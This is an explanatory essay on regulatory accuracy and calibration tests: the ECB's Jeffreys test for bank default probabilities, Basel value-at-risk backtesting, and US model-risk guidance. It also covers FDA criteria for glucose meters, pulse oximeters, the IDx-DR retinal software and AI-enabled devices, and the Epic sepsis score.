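The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, filled that gap. Each bank had validated its models in its own way, which made it hard to compare banks. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set out a common list of tests, with formulas, and a template for reporting the results every year. The document is not itself legally binding, but supervisory decisions addressed to the banks require them to report.

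### The Jeffreys test on one grade

The calibration test for PDs on that list is the Jeffreys test. At the start of the year, a grade contains N customers who are not in default, and the bank has assigned them a PD. At the end of the year, the bank counts how many of them defaulted, D.

The test treats the grade's true default rate as unknown and describes it with a probability distribution. Before the data come in, this is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, a conventional starting point known as the Jeffreys prior, which carries about as much weight as a single customer. Each default adds one to the first parameter and each customer who doesn't default adds one to the second, so the distribution at the end of the year has parameters D + 1/2 and N − D + 1/2. The p-value is the share of this distribution that lies at or below the bank's PD:

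p = F(PD; D + 1/2, N − D + 1/2)

F is the cumulative beta distribution. The result is roughly the probability, given the year's defaults, that the true default rate is no higher than the bank assumed. A low value suggests the PD is too low.

A bank expects ten defaults in a grade with 1,000 customers and a PD of 1%. If 15 customers default, the parameters are 15.5 and 985.5, and the spreadsheet formula BETA.DIST(0.01, 15.5, 985.5, TRUE) gives the p-value.

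| Defaults | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.002 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the grade passes with 15 defaults and fails with 16. But in its instructions for the test, the ECB asks for N, D, the PD and the p-value without specifying which p-values are acceptable.

The bank runs the test once for each grade and once for the whole portfolio. The grade tests can find errors that cancel out in the total, and the portfolio test can find an error too small to show up in any one grade. Suppose a portfolio of 10,000 customers has ten grades, each with ten expected defaults and twelve actual ones. Each grade has a p-value of about 0.25, which is unremarkable, but the portfolio has 120 defaults against an expected 100, which gives a p-value of about 0.025.

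Running many tests also produces false alarms. A bank with 15 grades and perfectly correct PDs could get a p-value below 0.05 in at least one grade in up to about half of all years. A supervisor who demanded a pass in every grade every year would be requiring the bank to deliberately set its PDs too high.

### "Calibrated" here means "not too low"

The Jeffreys test is one-sided, so it does not detect PDs that are too high. If the bank in the example had assigned the grade a PD of 3% and ten customers had defaulted, the p-value would be almost exactly 1, the best possible result, even though the PD was three times the observed rate. Gordon's test for home valuations has the same gap, because a model can pass it by overstating its error.

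The PD that the bank tests is also the final one used to calculate capital, rather than its best estimate. Under the ECB's definition, this PD includes regulatory floors, add-ons and the "margin of conservatism", an extra amount that banks add to cover weaknesses in their data and methods. Suppose the best estimate for the grade is 1% and the bank adds a margin of 0.3 percentage points. With 16 defaults, the margin raises the p-value from 0.036 to about 0.20, so the PD passes a test that the best estimate would have failed.

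This makes sense for a supervisor whose main concern is that the bank has enough capital. If the PD is too high, the bank holds more capital than it needs and depositors are safer. But the regulation also expects banks to use their ratings when approving credit, where an inflated PD can lead a bank to overcharge or reject a sound borrower. If a PD model "passed its calibration test", an engineer can conclude only that the year's defaults gave little evidence that the PDs were too low after the bank had added its margin. To find out whether the probabilities match the default frequencies, she would have to remove the margin and test for PDs that are too high as well as too low.

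### Defaults come in waves

The p-value formula in the Jeffreys test assumes that borrowers default independently of each other, which means a correlation of zero. But in a recession, many borrowers lose their jobs or their customers at the same time, so defaults cluster in bad years. The capital formula, which takes the tested PD as an input, accounts for this clustering with its correlation of 0.15.

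Correlation between defaults makes a large difference to the test. The table gives the chance that the p-value for the grade of 1,000 customers is below 0.05 in one year if the true long-run default rate is 1%. It first treats defaults as independent, then uses the correlation that the capital formula assumes for mortgages.

| Bank's PD | Defaults independent | Correlation of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
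| 1% (correct) | 5% | 20% |
| 0.6% (too low) | 42% | 31% |

With correlated defaults, the test rejects a correct PD four times as often as it should, because a bad year can produce as many defaults as a PD that is set too low. It also misses the low PD more often, because most years have fewer defaults than average. In a typical year this grade would have only about six, which is what a PD of 0.6% predicts. A bank could pass for several years in a row with a PD that is far too low for the next recession.

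Longer histories help more than larger portfolios, because adding customers from the same good year doesn't show how many would default in a bad one. EU law requires PDs based on long-run averages of one-year default rates, and most of the work is deciding which years to include. Suppose the default rate is 0.6% in three years out of four and 2.2% in the fourth. The long-run average is 1%, but a bank whose data start after the bad year will estimate 0.6%.

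The ECB (2026) addresses this in its guide to internal models, which explains how it interprets the regulation. The history should include at least the five most recent years. If defaults track the economy, the share of bad years should be no smaller than it was over the last 20 years or so. As a further check, the bank compares its average with the average for a fixed reference period. Current best practice is to use start dates from January 2008 to December 2018 for that period. If the bank's own figure is lower, it has to justify the difference or revise the estimate. These rules make it harder for a bank to get a low PD from a run of good years, though they don't make the Jeffreys test more accurate.

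### When almost nobody defaults

Portfolios of large companies, banks or governments may go for years without a default. A bank that assigns a PD of 0.1% to each of 200 large companies expects one default every five years. The p-value for a single year is 0.47 with no defaults, 0.06 with one and 0.005 with two. At a threshold of 0.05, the model still passes with one default, which is five times the expected number for the year.

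If the true default rate is 0.5%, five times the bank's PD, two or more companies will default in only about one year in four, so the bank will pass the test in the other three, even if defaults are independent. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that the PD is accurate, and a failure may be due to just one extra bankruptcy.

The ECB acknowledges the limits of statistical tests, "particularly in the case of small samples", and commits to considering them when it interprets results. For portfolios with few defaults, the ECB guide refers banks to outside evidence, such as default rates pooled across several banks. Another bank's borrowers may be riskier or safer, so under the guide, banks calculate internal and external default rates separately and compare them. External data get less weight as a bank's own default experience grows.

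### Ranking borrowers and rating the model

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, so the ECB has a separate test for discrimination. The test uses AUROC, which the ECB calls AUC, to measure how well the ratings separate customers who default from those who don't.

The test compares this year's AUC with the AUC when the bank developed the model:

S = (AUC at development − AUC now) / standard error of AUC now

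If the AUC has dropped from 0.80 to 0.76 and the standard error is 0.02, S is 2 and the p-value is 0.023, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If few customers defaulted and the standard error is 0.04, the same drop has a p-value of 0.16. Banks with few defaults can combine three years of data to get a steadier result. The test detects deterioration from the model's own past performance, so a model that never ranked borrowers well can still pass.

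The bank's validation staff, who must be independent of the model's developers, then translate their overall judgment of the model into one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No deficiencies |
| 2 | Minor deficiencies, with no significant bias in the risk estimates |
| 3 | Major deficiencies, such as a possible effect of 5% to 10% on risk-weighted assets |
| 4 | Severe deficiencies, such as a possible effect of 10% or more |

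Regulators calculate required capital from risk-weighted assets, so the scale measures an error by its effect on capital rather than by its p-value. Unlike the Jeffreys test, it counts overestimates as well as underestimates.

An error in PD can be "major" on the scale but too small for the test to detect. In the mortgage formula, using a PD of 0.9% when the correct figure is 1% lowers required capital by about 7%, enough for a "major" deficiency if the error affects the whole portfolio. In a grade of 1,000 customers, the same error means expecting nine defaults instead of ten, a difference nobody could detect in one year. Even if defaults were independent, the bank would need about 24,000 customers for a 50% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

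The ECB guide addresses this problem by asking banks to compare their average PDs, before any margin of conservatism, with the long-run default rate in their own data. The estimates are biased if there is a material difference for a whole segment of borrowers, or if the differences across grades tend to go in one direction. Banks shouldn't decide this by statistical significance alone. A lack of statistical evidence for a difference is "not sufficient to conclude that no material difference exists", so a bank can't dismiss a difference just because its sample is small. This check is closer to the engineer's idea of calibration than the Jeffreys test is, because it leaves out the margin and also covers PDs that are too high.

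The guide still doesn't specify what counts as material. It expects banks to set quantitative thresholds for their backtests and discrimination tests, and to investigate when a result crosses one. A bank could choose lenient thresholds, but it must also send the ECB the p-values from the common tests, so supervisors can compare its results with other banks' regardless of its thresholds.

### Machine learning in the rating model

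The June 2026 edition of the guide changed little except to remove the estimation of credit conversion factors. It keeps a chapter on machine learning, which the ECB loosely defines as hard-to-explain techniques that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or need large amounts of data. This definition excludes logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scoring.

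Banks often use the same historical data both to train the model that ranks borrowers and to calculate the default rate in each grade. The chapter warns that this can distort calibration. A flexible model can partly memorize which borrowers in its training data defaulted. It then sorts them into the bad grades more reliably than it would sort new borrowers, so the resulting PDs are too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky. A backtest on the training data still looks excellent, because the bank calculated the PDs from those same defaults. Only borrowers the model hasn't seen can reveal the error, which is why the guide puts particular weight on data from outside the training sample and from later periods.

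The ECB also expects banks to justify a model's complexity by the performance it adds, and to validate such models more often where their complexity and risk warrant it. A first switch from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one should generally count as a material change, which requires the supervisor's permission. If a model updates itself, the bank must keep material changes from taking effect automatically, since the last validation report might otherwise no longer describe the model in use.

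The chapter doesn't introduce a separate calibration test or pass mark for machine learning. The Jeffreys test uses only the PDs and the defaults, so it applies to a neural network just as it does to a logistic regression. For the same reason, it could also test a language model's answers.

### Counting bad days on the trading desk

Banks that trade securities face a different test, which has a pass mark. Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose at a given level of probability. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is €10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

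The Basel Committee introduced its backtest in 1996. The bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should average 2.5. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. Under the original rules, the basic requirement was three times the bank's VaR, scaled up to a ten-day period. The multiplier was 3.4 with five exceptions, rose with each additional exception to 3.85 with nine, and reached four with ten. A bank in the red zone thus needed a third more capital for the same VaR, and its supervisor would normally presume that the model was faulty.

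If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the odds for each zone:

| True chance of an exception per day | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A correct model falls in the yellow zone about one year in nine. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays in the green zone in 44% of years. With only 250 days of data, no choice of zones can avoid both errors. A lower limit would catch more bad models but penalize more good ones. The committee therefore made the penalty gradual, so that a bank with five exceptions, which may just have been unlucky, gets a much smaller penalty than one with nine.

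Here is how the two tests settle the six parts of a criterion.

| Part | PD test (ECB) | VaR test (Basel) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A customer defaults within a year | The day's loss exceeds the VaR |
| Reference truth | The bank's own definition of default, leaving out "technical" defaults caused by data or payment errors | The day's profit or loss |
| Population | Customers not in default at the start of the year, minus some exclusions | The last 250 trading days |
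| Statistic | Jeffreys p-value | Number of exceptions |
| Pass mark | Left to the bank | Four exceptions |
| Consequence | Investigation, and repairs if necessary | A higher capital multiplier |

The PD test leaves out some customers, such as those with ratings more than a year old, so a bank could improve its result by dropping customers who defaulted. The ECB discourages this by making banks report how many customers with old ratings they left out, their average PD and how many of them defaulted.

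### Too few exceptions, then far too many

The VaR test is also one-sided, with no zone for banks that have too few exceptions. A correct model has no exceptions in about 8% of years, so one such year is unremarkable, but five in a row would be very unlikely.

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared the VaR forecasts of six large US banks with their daily trading results and found that most of the forecasts were too high. Pérignon, Deng and Wang found an even clearer pattern in Canada in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008). Across 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest banks, a correct 99% VaR would have produced about 74 exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR), but there were only two. They attributed the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to banks giving too little credit for diversification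 when they combined the risks of different business lines.

A bank may be willing to overstate VaR, even though this raises its capital requirement, to avoid exceptions, which bring a higher multiplier and questions from the supervisor. Investors who read a published VaR as a true 99% figure would have overestimated these banks' trading risk in normal times.

In *An Evaluation of Bank Measures for Market Risk Before, During and After the Financial Crisis* (2014), O'Brien and Szerszeń found that large US banks' VaR had been very conservative before the crisis, but that losses exceeded it far too often during the crisis, and in clusters. The banks' methods had adjusted too slowly to the new market conditions.

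The same model can overstate risk and then, when volatility rises, greatly understate it. If daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports a VaR 50% higher than the correct one, it will have an exception about once every 16 years in calm markets. If volatility then doubles and the VaR stays the same, the bank will have about ten exceptions a year, enough for the red zone. A bank that started with a correct VaR would have about 31 a year.

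Averaged over a long enough period, the cautious bank's exceptions might come close to 1% of days. That average would again hide differences between groups, in this case calm and turbulent periods, and nobody knows in advance which comes next. Counting exceptions doesn't detect clustering either. A bank with four exceptions in one week and none for the rest of the year is in the green zone.

Regulators responded mainly by changing the capital formula rather than the backtest. In 2009, the Basel Committee added a second VaR based on a period of severe market stress. Its newer standard replaces VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The backtest still counts exceptions to a 99% VaR over 250 days, and the multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2. The change is still under way in Europe, and the ECB guide has separate chapters for banks using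 the old market risk models and banks moving to the new ones.

When markets fell sharply at the start of the pandemic in early 2020, the EU gave supervisors the power to disregard exceptions that didn't result from deficiencies in the model. There was a good case for this, because an automatic increase in capital requirements would have hit banks just when lending was most needed. But it also made the increase negotiable in the same conditions in which VaR models had failed before. A supervisor who wants to keep such a criterion credible would do better to write the exemption, and the evidence a bank needs for it, into the rule beforehand.

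### The American guidance without a pass mark

US regulators rely on general guidance for most models a bank uses, from credit scoring to fraud detection. From 2011, this guidance was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. The agencies behind the AVM rule referred lenders to it, among other guidance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

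The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance describes a backtest, which it calls "outcomes analysis", that compares a model's outputs with what happened. If the deviations are persistent and exceed the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The Federal Reserve lets the bank choose the statistic, sample and thresholds, but it expects "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to point them out, and have the standing to get them fixed. Effective challenge is assurance in the legal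 sense, since it concerns the people and procedures around a model rather than its error rate.

The law firm Davis Polk notes that many considered the 2011 guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, says the revision takes a more flexible approach and defines "model" more narrowly. A reasonable argument for flexibility is that the guidance covers thousands of models with very different purposes, and a test designed for defaults would make little sense for a model that forecasts deposits. The ECB can prescribe the Jeffreys test because it applies the test to one kind of prediction, with a yes-or-no outcome and a fixed period of one year.

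But, as with the home valuation rule, flexibility doesn't explain why there is no common way to report results, such as predicted and actual default rates by grade. A bank that sets wide thresholds and stays within them has done what the guidance describes, and without a common format, a supervisor can't easily tell that its models are worse than a competitor's.

### Generative AI and the missing request for information

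A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. For the excluded systems, the Federal Reserve tells banks to use their existing risk management to determine suitable controls.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC added that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such requests ask the industry and the public for comments and often precede new guidance.

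The agencies don't appear to have issued a request for comment on model risk or AI. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to December 2, includes a request for comment on banks' relationships with outside vendors, but none on either topic. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had already begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations.

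On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate such systems. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI in general.) In the framework, the OCC (2026) says this new material is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts.

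The framework doesn't create enforceable standards either, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). One of its six "pillars" is assurance, which the OCC describes as evidence that controls continue to work. The framework also covers testing and performance monitoring. According to the summary, a bank's metrics and thresholds "may be calibrated" to the possible consequences of a failure. "Calibrated" here means "adjusted", and a bank could adjust them carefully and still not know how often its language model is right when it reports 90% confidence.

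## Medical devices: error limits and claims of diagnostic accuracy

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices from thermometers to software that diagnoses eye disease. Under the device law of 1976, the maker of a high-risk device must give the agency "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. This is assurance in the lawyer's sense, but the FDA's regulations define it more fully than the home valuation rule defines "a high level of confidence". A device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population".

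So the standard specifies a kind of evidence and a population, but no number. It also applies less directly than it seems. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA sorts devices into three risk classes and that most AI devices fall in the middle one. Their makers usually show only that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which is called the 510(k) route. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead.

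The numbers mostly come from FDA guidance on particular kinds of devices. This guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the law. For measuring instruments, the guidance typically limits how far readings may be from a laboratory value. Diagnostic software usually has a performance goal, which sets how often it must reach the right diagnosis.

### Glucose meters

A home glucose meter estimates blood sugar from a drop of blood, and many people with diabetes use the reading to decide how much insulin to inject. In guidance from 2016, updated in 2020, the FDA recommends that 95% of a meter's readings fall within 15% of a laboratory value and 99% within 20%. For a laboratory value of 100 mg/dL, those ranges are 85 to 115 and 80 to 120. The maker tests the meter on at least 350 ordinary users, who take their own readings.

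The first limit has the same form as P10, the share of home valuations within 10% of the sale price. The second limit covers large errors, which P10 does not measure separately. In the mixed housing market from the home valuation section, 95.2% of valuations are within 15% of the true value, which just meets the first limit. But 3.2% are off by more than 20%, over three times the share the second limit allows.

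With 350 readings, up to 17 may miss the first limit and up to three the second. Both limits apply to the observed share, with no margin for chance. A meter whose true share within 15% is exactly 95% would therefore meet the first limit about half the time, and one whose true share is 93% about 7% of the time.

Like the valuation band, the criterion applies the same limit to errors in both directions. A person whose blood sugar is 65 mg/dL, and who needs sugar promptly, could get a reading of 74. That reading is within 15% of the true value, but it is above 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, so the person might do nothing. If the true value were 74 and the reading 65, the error would lead to an unnecessary snack. In separate guidance, the FDA recommends tighter limits for hospital meters because the patients are sicker.

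Meters sold in shops may be less accurate than those that passed the test before sale. Klonoff and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors*, ran three studies of each meter with a pass mark close to the FDA's. Six of the 18 passed all three studies and four passed none. The FDA had cleared many of these meters under older, looser limits, so the results are limited evidence about the current criterion.

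### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen saturation from how much light gets through. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, also absorbs light, so the estimate can depend on skin color. The reference value comes from a laboratory analysis of arterial blood.

The FDA's 2013 guidance limits the root-mean-square error over all paired measurements:

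error = √(Σ (oximeter reading − laboratory value)² / n)

For an ordinary clip-on fingertip pulse oximeter, the error limit is three percentage points. The maker collects at least 200 pairs of readings from at least ten healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the group, whichever is larger, should have dark skin.

The square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, so a consistent error in one direction raises it. But the limit applies to all volunteers together. In an invented example, an oximeter works well on lighter skin but reads three percentage points too high, on average, on darker skin.

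| Volunteers | Share of readings | Average error | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 85% | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Darker skin | 15% | +3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| All | 100% | +0.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The device passes by a wide margin, although it would clearly fail if the maker tested it only on people with darker skin. Reporting the groups separately wouldn't help much with only two dark-skinned volunteers. Each might contribute 20 readings, but 40 readings from two people are weak evidence of the device's accuracy on anyone else.

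Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, looked for such a difference in hospital records. They matched oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes, for patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital and for intensive care patients at 178 other hospitals. Among pairs in which the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%, a level that normally calls for treatment.

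| Patients | Black patients (95% confidence interval) | White patients (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 11.7% of 749 pairs (8.5–16.0%) | 3.6% of 2,778 pairs (2.5–4.7%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% of 939 pairs (12.2–23.3%) | 6.2% of 8,795 pairs (5.4–7.1%) |

In both sets of records, the oximeter missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The study used race as recorded in the charts, which is only a rough guide to skin color. It also covered only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test, and a patient's oxygen level can change in ten minutes. These problems could raise the rates for everyone, but it is harder to see how they would produce a threefold gap.

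The study also started from the oximeter's reading, which is more useful than averaging errors over a range of laboratory values, as the FDA's limit does. A nurse sees only the oximeter and needs to know how often a patient with a reading of 94% is in danger. A calibration check likewise starts from the model's output.

In January 2025, the FDA (2025) released draft guidance on testing and labeling pulse oximeters. According to OR Manager (2025), the draft aims to improve how the devices perform on darker skin. It would raise the number of participants from ten to at least 150, have makers grade participants' skin tone on a standard scale, and compare errors across skin tones. This would replace a single pooled limit with a check on each group, but would require a much larger study.

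The guidance wasn't final by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began that month, meaning the FDA will do it if resources permit.

### IDx-DR and goals set in advance

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and many patients don't get the regular eye exams that would catch the damage early. IDx-DR is software that reads photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and tells staff either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route in April 2018, making it the first AI system allowed to make such a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

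*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The software had to detect either swelling at the center of the retina or "more than mild" retinopathy, defined as a level on a standard severity scale.

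The reference standard came from a specialist reading center in Wisconsin. Its graders used wider, stereoscopic photographs taken by experienced photographers, along with cross-sectional scans of the retina, rather than relying only on the software's photographs. A grader given the same poor image as the software may make the same mistake, in which case their results would match but be wrong.

Before the trial, the company set goals of 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Either goal alone would be worthless, since software that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

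| Rate | Patients | FDA's figure | Published figure (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The two sets of figures differ because the trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of disease. The FDA's figures are simple shares of the patients tested. The published figures estimate how the software would do among ordinary clinic patients by adjusting for the extra recruitment. Specificity changes more, probably because patients with poor blood sugar control who don't have the disease are more likely to have mild damage, which is easier to mistake for the disease.

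Both rates exceeded their goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial doesn't show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The formal statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, and the lower ends of both confidence intervals were above them. "Sensitivity exceeded 85%" correctly describes the sample, but a buyer might easily take it as a guaranteed minimum.

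### Patients without a result

The sensitivity and specificity are based on the 819 patients who had both a software result and a reference grade. Another 33 had a reference grade, but the software rejected their images as too poor to read, so it gave a result for 96.1% of the patients with a reference grade. A developer can raise accuracy by lowering this rate, as with the hit rate of a home valuation model.

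If all 33 patients without a readable image had had the disease and the software had missed them, its sensitivity would have been 75%. If none had had it and the software had flagged them all, its specificity would have been 85%. These are extreme bounds, and a clinic can avoid missing disease in such patients by referring them all, though some of those visits will be unnecessary.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes two hypothetical skin disease detectors that use the same diagnostic model. One has a stricter filter for low-quality images and appears more accurate because some of the images it rejects are difficult cases rather than low-quality images. The FDA recommends reporting the share of cases rejected and repeating the analysis, counting every rejected case as an error.

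### What a positive result means

IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87% is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, not the probability that a flagged patient has it. In the trial, the software flagged 238 patients, of whom 173 (73%) had the disease. That 73% is an average over everyone flagged. A patient with obvious bleeding in the retina and one with a borderline image get the same result, although the first is much more likely to have the disease.

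The share of positive results that are correct, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how common the disease is. In its draft guidance, the FDA describes a fictitious program that screens for "Disease X" from an electrocardiogram. The program has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, and 20% of patients have the disease. The table adds two clinics where the disease is rarer, with 1,000 patients each.

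| Patients with the disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 168 | 136 | 55% |
| 100 (10%) | 84 | 153 | 35% |
| 50 (5%) | 42 | 162 | 21% |

The program is the same in every row, but in the third clinic about four of five positive results are wrong. If it displayed "55% likely" next to each positive result, it would be calibrated in the first clinic and badly overconfident in the third. The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but they may not if patients in the third clinic tend to have milder disease.

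This also affects which goals make sense. The goals for Disease X are a sensitivity of at least 75% and a positive predictive value of at least 50%. Given the program's sensitivity and specificity, it cannot meet the second goal where fewer than about 17% of patients have the disease. A company could meet that goal without improving the program by choosing hospitals where the disease is more common. A specificity goal is harder to meet this way, and a predictive value goal needs to state the prevalence it assumes.

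### What the FDA's draft asks about scores

Many diagnostic programs calculate a score and use a threshold to turn it into a yes or no. A lower threshold finds more of the people who are ill but also raises more false alarms. In the draft, the FDA asks makers to explain how they chose any threshold. If a hospital can change the threshold, the labeling should give the performance at each available setting and explain how users can tell which one is active.

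The draft also asks for "an explanation of any calibration of the model output". It lists a calibration plot, which compares predicted and observed risk, among the suitable methods for a program that gives a continuous risk score. It says software for predicting a patient's future course may need a calibration analysis. But it sets no maximum calibration error and doesn't specify bins, a sample size or a test, so a manufacturer could satisfy the request for an explanation with a paragraph of text.

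Elsewhere in the same document, the FDA uses "calibration" to mean adjusting an instrument. It asks for a description of any calibration that users must perform regularly to maintain performance. An engineer who searches the document for calibration requirements will find both this meaning and the one that concerns probabilities.

The draft treats uncertainty mainly as information the FDA's reviewers need to interpret a device's outputs. Where no other rule applies, it suggests measuring the variation between repeated tests of the same patient, by the same operator or by different ones. This variation is a real source of uncertainty, especially for an app that works from phone photographs. But a program that gives a patient a score of 0.90 three times in a row can still be poorly calibrated, and the draft notes that a study of repeated tests doesn't measure the true diagnosis.

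Users should get an explanation of what the output means and of any figures or graphics that give it context. The draft doesn't ask for a probability next to every result, which is arguably sensible because an uncalibrated percentage could do more harm than a plain "refer" result. The FDA similarly says that tools that try to explain a model's output can increase users' confidence, but can also "significantly mislead users" if the maker hasn't tested them with the people who will rely on them.

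The draft is much stricter about evidence for a whole device. The maker should set goals before the study, justify them clinically, and test them against the end of a 95% confidence interval. Relying only on the observed rate is "not generally acceptable" as the main analysis. Disease X passes because the lower limits are 82.9% for sensitivity and 54.1% for the predictive value. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and three US sites in different regions may be enough.

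The maker still proposes the goal, and the draft is more lenient about subgroups. These should include sex, age, race and equipment brand, but the study needs enough patients to draw a statistical conclusion about a subgroup only if the maker makes a specific claim about it. This is reasonable when there are dozens of possible subgroups, and the study should still include a meaningful number of patients from each. But it could leave a gap like the one in pulse oximetry unproven, because the confidence interval for a small subgroup will often be wide enough to include both good and poor performance.

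The Disease X example also shows how easy it is to lose track of where a number came from. The program's sensitivity was 87% on data held back during development and 84% in the validation study at five health systems. The table comparing it with an older device uses the 87% figure, against 82% for the older device, and concludes that the new program performs better. With the validation figure, the advantage shrinks from five percentage points to two. The two devices were also tested on different patients, although the draft says elsewhere that a device and its comparator should be tested on the same ones.

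The FDA hasn't finalized this guidance either. It was on the agency's "B-list" of documents to finalize in fiscal 2026, and Taylor reports that it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft in October 2026. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than requirements.

### A sepsis score outside its maker's data

A well-known failure involved software that the FDA hadn't authorized. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a score that rises with a patient's estimated risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic developed the score with about 400,000 patient records from three health systems and reported an AUROC, the measure of discrimination, between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used the score, but few independent results were available.

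Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They analyzed 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. They also found poor calibration. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
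|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The score missed two thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Sepsis occurred in only 12% of the stays with an alert, compared with 7% of all stays. A different threshold could reduce either the missed cases or the false alarms, but only by increasing the other. The more serious problem was how poorly the score ranked patients by risk, which recalibration wouldn't improve.

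The results disagree with Epic's figures partly because Epic had identified sepsis largely from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The timing of the prediction matters too. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) later reported an AUROC of 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The AUROC fell to 0.62 with only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the score's information apparently came from doctors who already suspected an infection.

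A hospital that wants early warnings needs the last of these figures. An accurate claim of "AUROC of 0.87" would be nearly useless to it. Epic disputed the Michigan team's approach, but in 2022 it released a revised version of its model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

An FDA review that followed the 2025 draft would probably have exposed the problem earlier, because the draft asks for data from outside hospitals and a reference standard suited to the clinical task. But not all such software needs a review. The Congressional Research Service explains that a 2016 law exempts some programs that support clinical decisions if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Developers can struggle to tell whether their product is exempt.

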